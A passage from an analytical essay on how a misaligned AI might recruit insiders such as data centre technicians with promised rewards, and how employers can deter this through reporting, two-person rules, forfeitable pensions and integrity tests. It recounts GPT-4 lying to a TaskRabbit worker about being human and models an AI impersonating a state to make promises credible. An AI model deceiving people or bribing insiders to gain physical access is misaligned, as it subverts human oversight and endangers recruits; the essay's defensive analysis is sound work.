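Each of these figures comes from only 10 to 15 people, and the evidence for the robot is weak. The experiment also took place in 2019, before most people had talked to a fluent chatbot. It suggests that a promise works partly because the listener imagines a person who would feel bad about breaking it.

If so, making a chatbot seem more human might make people trust it more. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues tested this in two experiments that together covered ten countries (*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, 2025). The second, which measured trust with real money, involved 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. After chatting with GPT-4o for about four minutes, each person received 100 points and could send any number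 to the chatbot. The researchers tripled whatever the person sent, and the chatbot decided how much to return.

The researchers told participants that the chatbot's goal was to maximise its own points. A chatbot that did only that would return nothing, so anyone who took the warning literally should have sent nothing. Human partners are usually more generous. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) cites a review of earlier trust games in which people returned about 37% of the tripled sum, or about $1.12 for every dollar sent.

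Some participants met a chatbot with a human name, a warm manner and a variable typing speed, and others met a plain, factual one. The first group saw its chatbot as more human, but on average the two groups entrusted almost the same amount. Brazilians, however, said they trusted the more humanlike chatbot more, while Japanese participants said they trusted one version of it less. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also found that people who saw the chatbot as more human tended to trust it more, but this may only mean that trusting people are more willing to see a machine as human.

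Trust in machines relative to humans also varies between countries. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) found that Americans cooperated significantly less with artificial agents than with people in two classic games, but found no such reluctance in Japan. According to Anwar and Georgalos, the bias against machines is clearest in one-off games without conversation. They also cite an experiment in which people believed individual promises less when an AI had written them.

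People evidently don't reject an AI's word on principle. But the most anyone could lose in these experiments was a bonus of a few euros, and nobody had to commit a crime. Higher stakes would make many people more careful, while someone desperate for money or a cure might become less careful. These laboratory games cannot show which effect would be stronger in a technician.

### Recruits who don't know who is paying

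An AI seeking help would not have to reveal that it is an AI. In text messages, it could pose as a criminal, a company or a foreign intelligence service. The recruit would then estimate s and h for that false identity instead of for the AI.

The next table shows how much this could change the smallest reward that the technician would accept, with the expected cost kept at $400,000 and D at 0.7. The probabilities are invented.

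| Who the technician thinks is making the promise | s | h | Smallest acceptable reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned AI that hopes to take power | 0.1 | 0.05 | About $114 million |
| The same AI, if the technician thinks it fairly honest | 0.1 | 0.57 | About $10 million |
| A foreign intelligence service | 0.95 | 0.4 | About $1.5 million |

A service that already has a budget can pay without winning anything first, so the technician would accept a much smaller promise from it, and a smaller promise is easier to believe. By impersonating a state, an AI could benefit from a reputation it hadn't earned.

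People already work for promised rewards from people they cannot identify. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, police in several European countries have arrested people whom anonymous handlers recruited online to commit arson and other sabotage. Nobody has shown that any of these handlers was an AI, but their recruits had little more information for judging a handler's promises than an AI's recruit would have.

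Dylan Earl, a young British man, contacted the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, on Telegram and said he wanted to carry out a series of "missions". His contact told him to use *The Americans*, a television drama about Soviet spies, as a manual. In March 2024, men Earl had recruited burned a London warehouse that sent goods to Ukraine, including satellite internet terminals. According to the BBC's *Men jailed over arson attack for Russia on Ukrainian business in London*, Earl was supposed to receive £9,000 but got less because he had acted early, without his handler's approval.

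Earl could do little to enforce payment of the original sum. Mrs Justice Cheema-Grubb noted in her sentencing remarks, *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2025), that "no Russian national was exposed to discovery or capture", so a threat to confess would have given him little leverage.

Roman Lavrynovych, a 22-year-old Ukrainian in London, was promised even less. Vibe 107.6's *Two found guilty over arson attacks on car and homes* (2026) reports that a Telegram contact called "El Money" offered him £3,000 in cryptocurrency. Over five days in May 2025, there were fires at a car and two homes in London, all linked to the prime minister, Keir Starmer. A jury convicted Lavrynovych and Stanislav Carpiuc of conspiracy in June 2026 and acquitted Petro Pochynok, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Two men convicted of arson attacks on north London properties* (2026).

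According to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Sentencing Remarks R v Lavrynovych Ors* (2026), the first job required Lavrynovych to film the burning car and send the recording as proof. He gave his phone to Pochynok, who ran off once he realised what was happening, leaving only two seconds of film. El Money sent Lavrynovych back the next day for more, but the car was gone, and he was not paid. The judge found that he neither knew nor cared whose car it had been. He had accepted other "grubby little tasks" from the same contact for promised cash.

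The missing payment apparently did not end the arrangement, since the fires at the two homes followed within days. The Metropolitan Police's *Two men sentenced for conspiracy to commit arson* describes Telegram messages in which El Money recruited him, gave him instructions and promised payment. According to Hit 96.7's *Ukrainian man found guilty of setting on fire houses*, the account wrote to him in Russian and Ukrainian, and the prosecution never told the jury who or what was behind it.

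Both handlers kept the power to decide whether the recruit had met the terms. El Money demanded proof that the car had burned, but Lavrynovych had no comparable proof that the money existed. When a recruit started early or filmed too little, the handler had an excuse to pay less or nothing. An AI could write its terms in the same way, so a recruit might go unpaid even after correctly judging that the AI kept its literal promises.

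The rewards elsewhere in Europe have also been modest. Lithuanian prosecutors said that the promised reward for an arson attack on an IKEA shop in Vilnius in May 2024 included €10,000 and a used BMW. Recruits who trust an anonymous promiser can also suffer much worse than going unpaid. Ukraine's security service says that in March 2025 Russian handlers remotely set off a bomb that two teenage recruits were carrying in Ivano-Frankivsk. One of them died. A handler who kills a recruit avoids paying the reward and prevents the recruit from testifying.

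These cases are hard to reconcile with a recruit who calculates carefully. If Lavrynovych had been certain of his £3,000, and had valued the years he might spend in prison at £500,000, the job would have made sense only if his chance of getting caught was below 0.6%. He may have badly underestimated the risk, or not thought about it. The inequality is therefore more useful for judging when a promise deserves belief than for predicting who will act on one.

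The cases are good evidence that an unidentified account can get people to commit serious crimes for small sums. They are weaker evidence about a deferred fortune, because these recruits expected payment soon after the job. They were also not betraying a trusted position. A data centre technician with a good salary and a clean record has more to lose than a casual arsonist, and also has access that the arsonist lacks.

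### AI agents that hire people

An early test showed how an AI could hide what it was from someone it asked to do an ordinary job. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, a nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could get people to help it. With researchers' assistance, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it was a person with poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle.

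By 2026 AI agents could openly look for human help. RentAHuman, a website launched that February, lets agents hire people for tasks in the physical world, such as running errands. People who register there know their client may be an AI, and they expect a normal fee for ordinary work.

An AI could get some physical help without making a promise that is hard to believe. Someone paid $40 to collect a parcel doesn't need to believe in a large future reward, or to know what the parcel is for. But a technician asked to let a stranger into a guarded server room would know that this wasn't an ordinary errand, and would have to decide whether the reward was worth the risk.

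## How such rewards come to light and how they can be deterred

A technician who turns down such an offer can also report it, and tips are the most common way organisations discover fraud by their own staff. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases that its examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43% of them, internal audits 15% and reviews by managers 13%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, and customers and suppliers about a third.

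These figures exclude undiscovered fraud. The examiners volunteered the cases, 43% of them from the United States and Canada. Nine in ten also involved theft or misuse of the employer's property, which an auditor may notice in the accounts. A promise creates no discrepancy in the accounts, so tips probably matter even more for detecting deferred rewards, though nobody has measured this.

The most common warning sign in the ACFE cases was living beyond one's means, which 39% of the fraudsters did. A recruit who is still waiting for a reward may not show this sign, because they have no extra money to spend. An unusually close relationship with a supplier or customer can be visible much earlier, and it appeared in 29% of the corruption cases.

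Several of the bargains described so far also came to light because someone reported them. A former lover told officials about Robert Burke, and the foreign government that Nathan Laatsch approached reported him to the United States.

### Colleagues who noticed

A deferred reward may be invisible, but colleagues may see what the recruit does to earn it. *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern* (Wood and Marshall-Mies, 2003) describes two spies in the US Navy whose colleagues saw signs of their spying. Jerry Whitworth's colleagues saw him copying a sensitive communications line without permission, noticed classified papers in his locker and knew he took them home. They assumed he was catching up on work, and nobody reported him before his arrest. Jonathan Pollard, an analyst who spied for Israel, was caught after a colleague saw him carry a package of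 top secret material to a car late one Friday and reported it.

Workers with security clearances have a duty to report such behaviour, but very few do. Wood and Marshall-Mies spoke to security staff and managers at 20 agencies and ran focus groups with supervisors and workers. Participants said they would report an obvious threat but hesitated to report colleagues' personal problems, because they could not see the connection with national security and feared harming a colleague or suffering for it themselves. Many also found the rules too vague to follow.

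The two researchers recommended a short list of behaviours that staff must report. ODNI's *Personnel Security* now includes one, limited to serious behaviour that requires little or no speculation. A data centre could add its own examples, such as a colleague who lets a visitor skip the usual checks or mentions a benefit promised in return for access.

### Limits on later jobs

American rules on later employment mostly restrict what former officials do in a new job, not whether they can take it. Under 18 U.S.C. 207, former officials may never represent a company before the government on a contract they worked on personally and substantially. Senior officials also may not lobby their old agency for a year after leaving. A procurement law bars some officials from accepting a contractor's pay for a year after they handle a contract worth more than $10 million. Burke joined Next Jump ten months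 after ordering a $355,000 contract, which was far too small for that ban to apply.

A longer ban on taking a promised job would make the promise worth less, because the official would wait longer for the reward and the company would have more time to back out. Suppose a company promises an official a job worth $1 million, and the official values a dollar next year at 90 cents today. A two-year wait cuts the value to $810,000. If there is also a one-in-ten chance each year that the company backs out, the value falls to about $656,000. The company could respond by promising more, but it would then save more by breaking its promise.

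Such bans mostly burden honest officials, who lose two years of work in the field they know best, and may deter some good candidates from joining the government. The research on SEC lawyers also suggests that the hope of a private job makes some officials work harder. Nobody can count the bargains that the bans prevent, and a foreign intelligence service or an AI could avoid them by rewarding officials in some other way.

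### Disclosure

A duty to disclose job talks, gifts and relatives' benefits forces a recruit either to reveal the promise or to lie about it. The lie creates evidence years before any payment does. False statements helped to convict Burke and Candace Claiborne. Disclosure takes fairly few resources, but it depends on someone checking the answers. At JPMorgan, bankers used the compliance form to disguise the hires it was supposed to prevent.

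Clearance holders must also report attempts to entice them into revealing classified information, even if they refuse. But a request to open a private company's server room may involve no classified information, so the company would need its own reporting rule, covering promises as well as benefits already received.

### Making each side fear the other

A reward for confessing can make corrupt partners distrust each other. If the first to report goes free and collects a bonus while the other is punished, each has to worry that the other will report first.

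Wu and Abbink (2013), in *Reward Self-Reporting to Deter Corruption*, tested rewards for self-reporting in a laboratory bribery game. The rewards strongly deterred bribery when players did not expect to meet again, but only weakly when they did. In the published version, Abbink and Wu (2017) report that letting both sides confess was highly effective. These results suggest that rewarding self-reporting could help deter deferred promises between strangers, who have no other dealings to protect. Long-standing business partners have more reason to stay silent.

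Leniency can also help corrupt partners enforce a bargain. Engel, Goerg and Yu (2016), in *Symmetric vs. asymmetric punishment regimes for collusive bribery*, ran the same experiment in Bonn and Shanghai. When the briber faced a milder punishment than the official, bribers reported more often and officials were more likely to grant the favour. This is probably because a briber with little to fear can credibly threaten to report an official who takes the money and does nothing.

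With a deferred reward, the recruit delivers first and then waits to be paid. If the law lets recruits confess at any time without punishment, their threat to confess unless paid becomes believable, which makes the original promise more credible. In the earlier example of a company executive, a rise of ten percentage points in the chance of exposure made a promise of up to $200,000 self-enforcing. If leniency increased that rise to fifty points, the limit would be $1 million.

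*Fighting Corruption with Asymmetric Penalties and Leniency* recommends punishing officials less for taking a bribe than for doing the favour in return. For deferred rewards, this suggests giving full immunity to a recruit who reports an offer before acting on it. For recruits who have already acted, leniency could expire after, for example, 30 days. A technician who regretted opening a door would then have a reason to confess while the developer might still limit the damage, but could not use the offer of leniency to back a threat to confess five years later. The deadline would need testing because it would also discourage late confessions.

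*Asymmetric Sanctions and Corruption* (Perrotta Berlin, Dufwenberg and colleagues, 2026), a study of a 1997 Chinese reform, found that offering leniency to both those who give bribes and those who take them can weaken the incentive to report. Corruption prosecutions fell sharply after the reform. The researchers suggest that the authorities had become more tolerant of small bribes, although the fall could also mean that fewer bribes were paid.

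### Offers that might be a test

In a covert integrity test, a tester offers a worker a bribe or creates some other chance to misbehave. Such tests catch some people, but they also make every real offer more suspect. Suppose that in a workforce of 1,000, one worker receives a real corrupt offer each year and 50 receive test offers. A worker who cannot tell them apart should put the chance that an offer is real at one in 51, or about 2%. Promises of future reward are especially easy to imitate because the tester does not need to show any money.

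Most of the evidence comes from police forces. U4's *The efficacy of undercover integrity testing in preventing corruption*, a review by an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, gives these results.

| Programme | People or tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York, random tests, 1990s | 355 tests of 762 officers | No criminal failures, 7 procedural ones |
| New York, tests of suspected officers, 1990s | 45 tests | 12 criminal failures, 1 procedural one |
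| New South Wales, 1996–1999 | 90 operations | 37% failed |
| Romania, 2007–2010 | 136 employees | 28% failed |
| Romania, 2011–2013 | 239 employees | 16% failed |
| Hungary, over ten years | 8,830 tests | 137 led to criminal or administrative proceedings |

Tests of people already under suspicion naturally catch more offenders than random tests do. The low failure rate in New York's random tests might mean that most officers were honest, or that they recognised simple scenarios as tests. The fall in Romania might reflect better behaviour, better guessing about what was a test, or a different choice of people to test.

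Testing may do more good by encouraging reports. Moldovan officials reported 18 bribe offers and similar approaches in the first seven and a half months of 2014. After a testing law took effect, they reported 158 in the remaining four and a half months, a rise from about 2 a month to 35. The authorities also held 472 training sessions, so testing may not account for the whole rise. DCAF (2021), a Geneva centre that studies the governance of police and armed forces, reports a smaller rise of 58% for Moldova, apparently using a different measure. It adds that New York officers reported many more bribe offers after testing began.

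Corrupt workers can adapt to undercover tests. Some Hungarian traffic police reportedly began to demand bribes from foreign drivers, who were less likely to be undercover officers. A data centre worker might similarly trust only offers from old friends, whose promises are the most credible anyway.

Tests are also expensive to stage and can make honest people anxious. U4 cites a 1996 review by the accounting firm KPMG that concluded the benefits of New York's random tests did not justify their cost. Some officers there reportedly became paranoid about handling valuables.

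Courts have also set limits on integrity tests. In Moldova, a tester pretended to fell a tree illegally, then offered an environmental inspector, Ivan Cavca, brandy, fish, money and a chainsaw. Cavca refused and recorded the offence, but later accepted the chainsaw and lost his job. The European Court of Human Rights held that his trial had been unfair because the Moldovan courts had ignored his argument that the tester provoked him. Anti-Corruption Portal's *ECtHR Differentiates between Provocations and Integrity Testing* (2025) explains that the court still accepted testing in principle. Its conditions included approval by a judge, a focus on jobs with a known corruption risk, and disciplinary rather than criminal penalties.

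Some realistic tests would be too cruel for an employer to run, such as promising a fake cure to the parent of a dying child to see how the parent responds.

### Two people for one door

If opening a guarded room takes two people, a promiser has to convince both. In the earlier example, each of 300 people had a 1% chance of believing an AI's offer, so the chance that at least one would believe it was about 95%. If the employer divides them into 150 fixed pairs, the chance that both members of at least one pair believe it falls to about 1.5%. The promiser also runs twice the risk that someone in the pair will report the offer.

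If any two of the 300 staff can arrange to work together, the chance of finding two believers among them is about 80%, so managers should assign partners. Rotating partners makes private bargains harder to form, but over time it also increases the chance that two willing people will share a shift.

The calculation assumes that the two decide independently, but friends may persuade each other, and a recruit who vouches for the promiser can make the promise more credible. Collusion is common. In the ACFE data, 49% of frauds involved two or more perpetrators, though this figure overstates collusion between colleagues because some of the perpetrators were outsiders such as suppliers.

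Joint decisions may also change how people behave. Schikora ran a laboratory game in which two officials decided together and an honest one could veto a corrupt choice. The study separates two opposing effects on corruption, and earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether groups behave better than individuals, so adding a second person does not automatically guard against corruption.

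Suppose a data centre has 20 critical jobs a day, each lasting an hour. Assigning a second person to each job would take 20 more hours of labour, or two to three extra workers a day. Both people should be in the room, because an AI might be able to impersonate someone who approves the work remotely.

### Pay that a dishonest worker would lose

Deferred pay can encourage honesty as well as betrayal. *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) proposed giving people in positions of trust a valuable pension that they would lose if caught misbehaving.

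Suppose a worker is offered a bribe b, has a chance p of getting caught, and would then lose a pension worth W today. A worker who cares only about money refuses if

pW > b.

If b is $50,000 and p is 0.1, W must exceed $500,000. The expected cost of $400,000 in the earlier example of an AI's offer is calculated the same way, with prison and lost earnings in place of the pension.

A recruit values a doubtful promise less than cash, so a smaller pension is enough to deter the recruit from accepting it. In the next table, p stays at 0.1 and the recruit values a dollar next year at 90 cents today.

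| Offer | Value to the recruit today | Pension needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 in cash | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| $50,000 in five years, with 20% credibility | About $5,900 | About $59,000 |
| $1 million in five years, with 5% credibility | About $29,500 | About $295,000 |
| $1 million in five years, with 20% credibility | About $118,000 | About $1.18 million |

A deferred reward leaves fewer traces than cash, which lowers the chance of getting caught. But a promise of $50,000 is worth only about 12% as much to the recruit as the cash, so it is easier to deter unless deferral cuts the chance of getting caught to less than 12% of what it was, from 10% to below about 1.2%. The chance might be that low if investigators rely entirely on bank records, but probably not if they also receive tips.

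The employer's promise has an advantage over the spy's, because a court will usually enforce a pension. But the employer might invent misconduct to avoid paying, so someone independent should decide whether a worker has forfeited the pension. The pension must also remain open to forfeiture after retirement, because a deferred reward may arrive then.

An extra $500,000 for each of 300 workers would cost $150 million. To offset such a cost, Becker and Stigler proposed charging recruits an entrance fee and returning its value through their pay and pension, but few technicians could afford one. An employer could instead hold back part of the normal salary or shares, but new employees would have little to lose because little would have been held back yet.

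### How the United States takes pensions away

American law uses the threat of losing a federal pension mainly to deter spies. Congress passed the Hiss Act in 1954 after a jury convicted Alger Hiss, a former State Department official, of perjury in a case about secrets passed to a communist agent. The Congressional Research Service's *Loss of Federal Pensions for Members of Congress Convicted of Certain Offenses* explains that the act originally covered bribery too. Congress removed bribery from the act in 1961, partly because members worried about leaving officials' innocent families destitute.

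Federal workers convicted of espionage, treason or certain other national security crimes now lose their pensions, even if they resign first, though they can reclaim their own contributions. Their spouses normally lose any share too, but can keep a spousal pension if the Attorney General finds that they fully cooperated with the investigation. This gives a spouse who knows about a secret promise a strong reason to help investigators.

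According to the Global Anticorruption Blog's *Corruption and Federal Pensions*, most federal employees convicted of bribery remain eligible for their pensions. The Hiss Act's list of crimes that forfeit a pension includes none of Burke's four crimes. It also omits the conspiracy charge to which Claiborne pleaded guilty, although she had dealt with Chinese agents. In the formula, W depends on the crime prosecutors can prove, so a plea bargain can reduce it to zero.

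Under a separate rule in force since 2007, members of Congress can lose their congressional pensions if convicted of certain corruption offences. *Fifteen Years after Reform Laws* (2022), from the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, a group that campaigns for lower government spending, found no confirmed case of this happening. Appeals delayed some forfeitures, and plea deals avoided others. Corrine Brown, a former congresswoman from Florida, won a retrial after her conviction on 18 counts, then pleaded guilty to a tax offence that the rule did not cover. She kept a pension of about $71,000 a year, according to the foundation's *Congress Moves to Halt Pensions for Congressional Convicts* (2026), which describes a new bill to cover more offences. Because the penalty is so rarely imposed, it probably deters few people.

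### When an AI makes the promise

An employer can explain to staff why an AI's promise of a distant fortune is unreliable. The AI may never be able to pay, a later version may not honour the debt, and once it no longer needs people it may have no reason to pay. A larger offer solves none of these problems. Trainers should avoid claiming that an AI never pays, because it might well pay promptly for small favours while it needs help, and staff who saw this would stop believing the trainers.

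The advice should cover any anonymous promiser, because an AI could pose as a company or a foreign state. The cases of Dylan Earl and Roman Lavrynovych, whose handlers gave them less than promised or nothing, would make good teaching material.

The employer can also offer a guaranteed reward for reporting. In the earlier example, a technician valued an AI's promise of $10 million at $35,000. A $50,000 reward for reporting the offer would be worth more, even if the AI convinced the technician that there was no risk of getting caught. The AI could respond by promising $15 million, which would be worth $52,500 at the same probabilities, so the reward works best alongside the warning about bigger promises.

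Paying $50,000 for every report would be expensive if the employer also ran 50 tests a year. The employer could instead pay $1,000 for reporting a test and $50,000 for reporting a real offer. If only one offer in 51 were real, a report would be worth about $2,000 on average and the promise of $10 million only about $700, so reporting would still be the better choice.

Nobody has yet published a trial of such rewards or warnings against an AI's promises. The closest evidence comes from bribery games with small stakes and from police officers who received ordinary bribe offers. Neither shows what a parent would do if promised a cure for their child. An employer's help with medical costs, or a temporary move away from critical equipment, might matter more to that parent than a bonus. Jeffrey Carney, an American who spied for East Germany, said from prison that someone should have told his supervisor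 he had a problem. Wood and Marshall-Mies quote him as saying this would have stopped the process "at least for a while". Carney had reason to blame others, but his suggestion is sensible.

### False accusations, privacy and suspicion

Most reports about colleagues would probably concern innocent people. Suppose one worker in 1,000 has accepted a secret promise, and colleagues have a 50% chance of reporting that worker and a 1% chance of wrongly reporting each of the others. They would make about 20 false reports for every true one, so about 95% of reports would be wrong. Paying people to report could make this worse by encouraging them to invent offers they never received or accuse rivals.

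A misaligned AI could also exploit a system that pays for reports, by forging messages that make an honest guard look corrupt. Employers should therefore treat each report as a reason to investigate, not as proof, and pay only for those they can corroborate. They should also investigate quickly, because innocent people can lose promotions during a slow inquiry, as happened in the "Fat Leonard" case.

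Covert tests and questions about private benefits also intrude on people who have done nothing wrong, and relatives may never have agreed to be scrutinized. In 2015 Moldova's Constitutional Court struck down parts of the testing law for interfering with private life and undermining the presumption of innocence. Parliament amended the law the next year.

Suspicion can also undermine the reporting that an employer most needs, because workers who expect their employer to trick them may share less with its security staff. One manager, explaining why teams stick together, told Wood and Marshall-Mies that "Big Brother is not the American way." But police in the Australian state of Victoria generally accepted tests of officers already under suspicion, according to a study cited by U4. Australian agencies reported more damage to morale from random tests, so an employer that uses them has good reason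 to limit them to the few jobs in which a single act could do irreversible harm.
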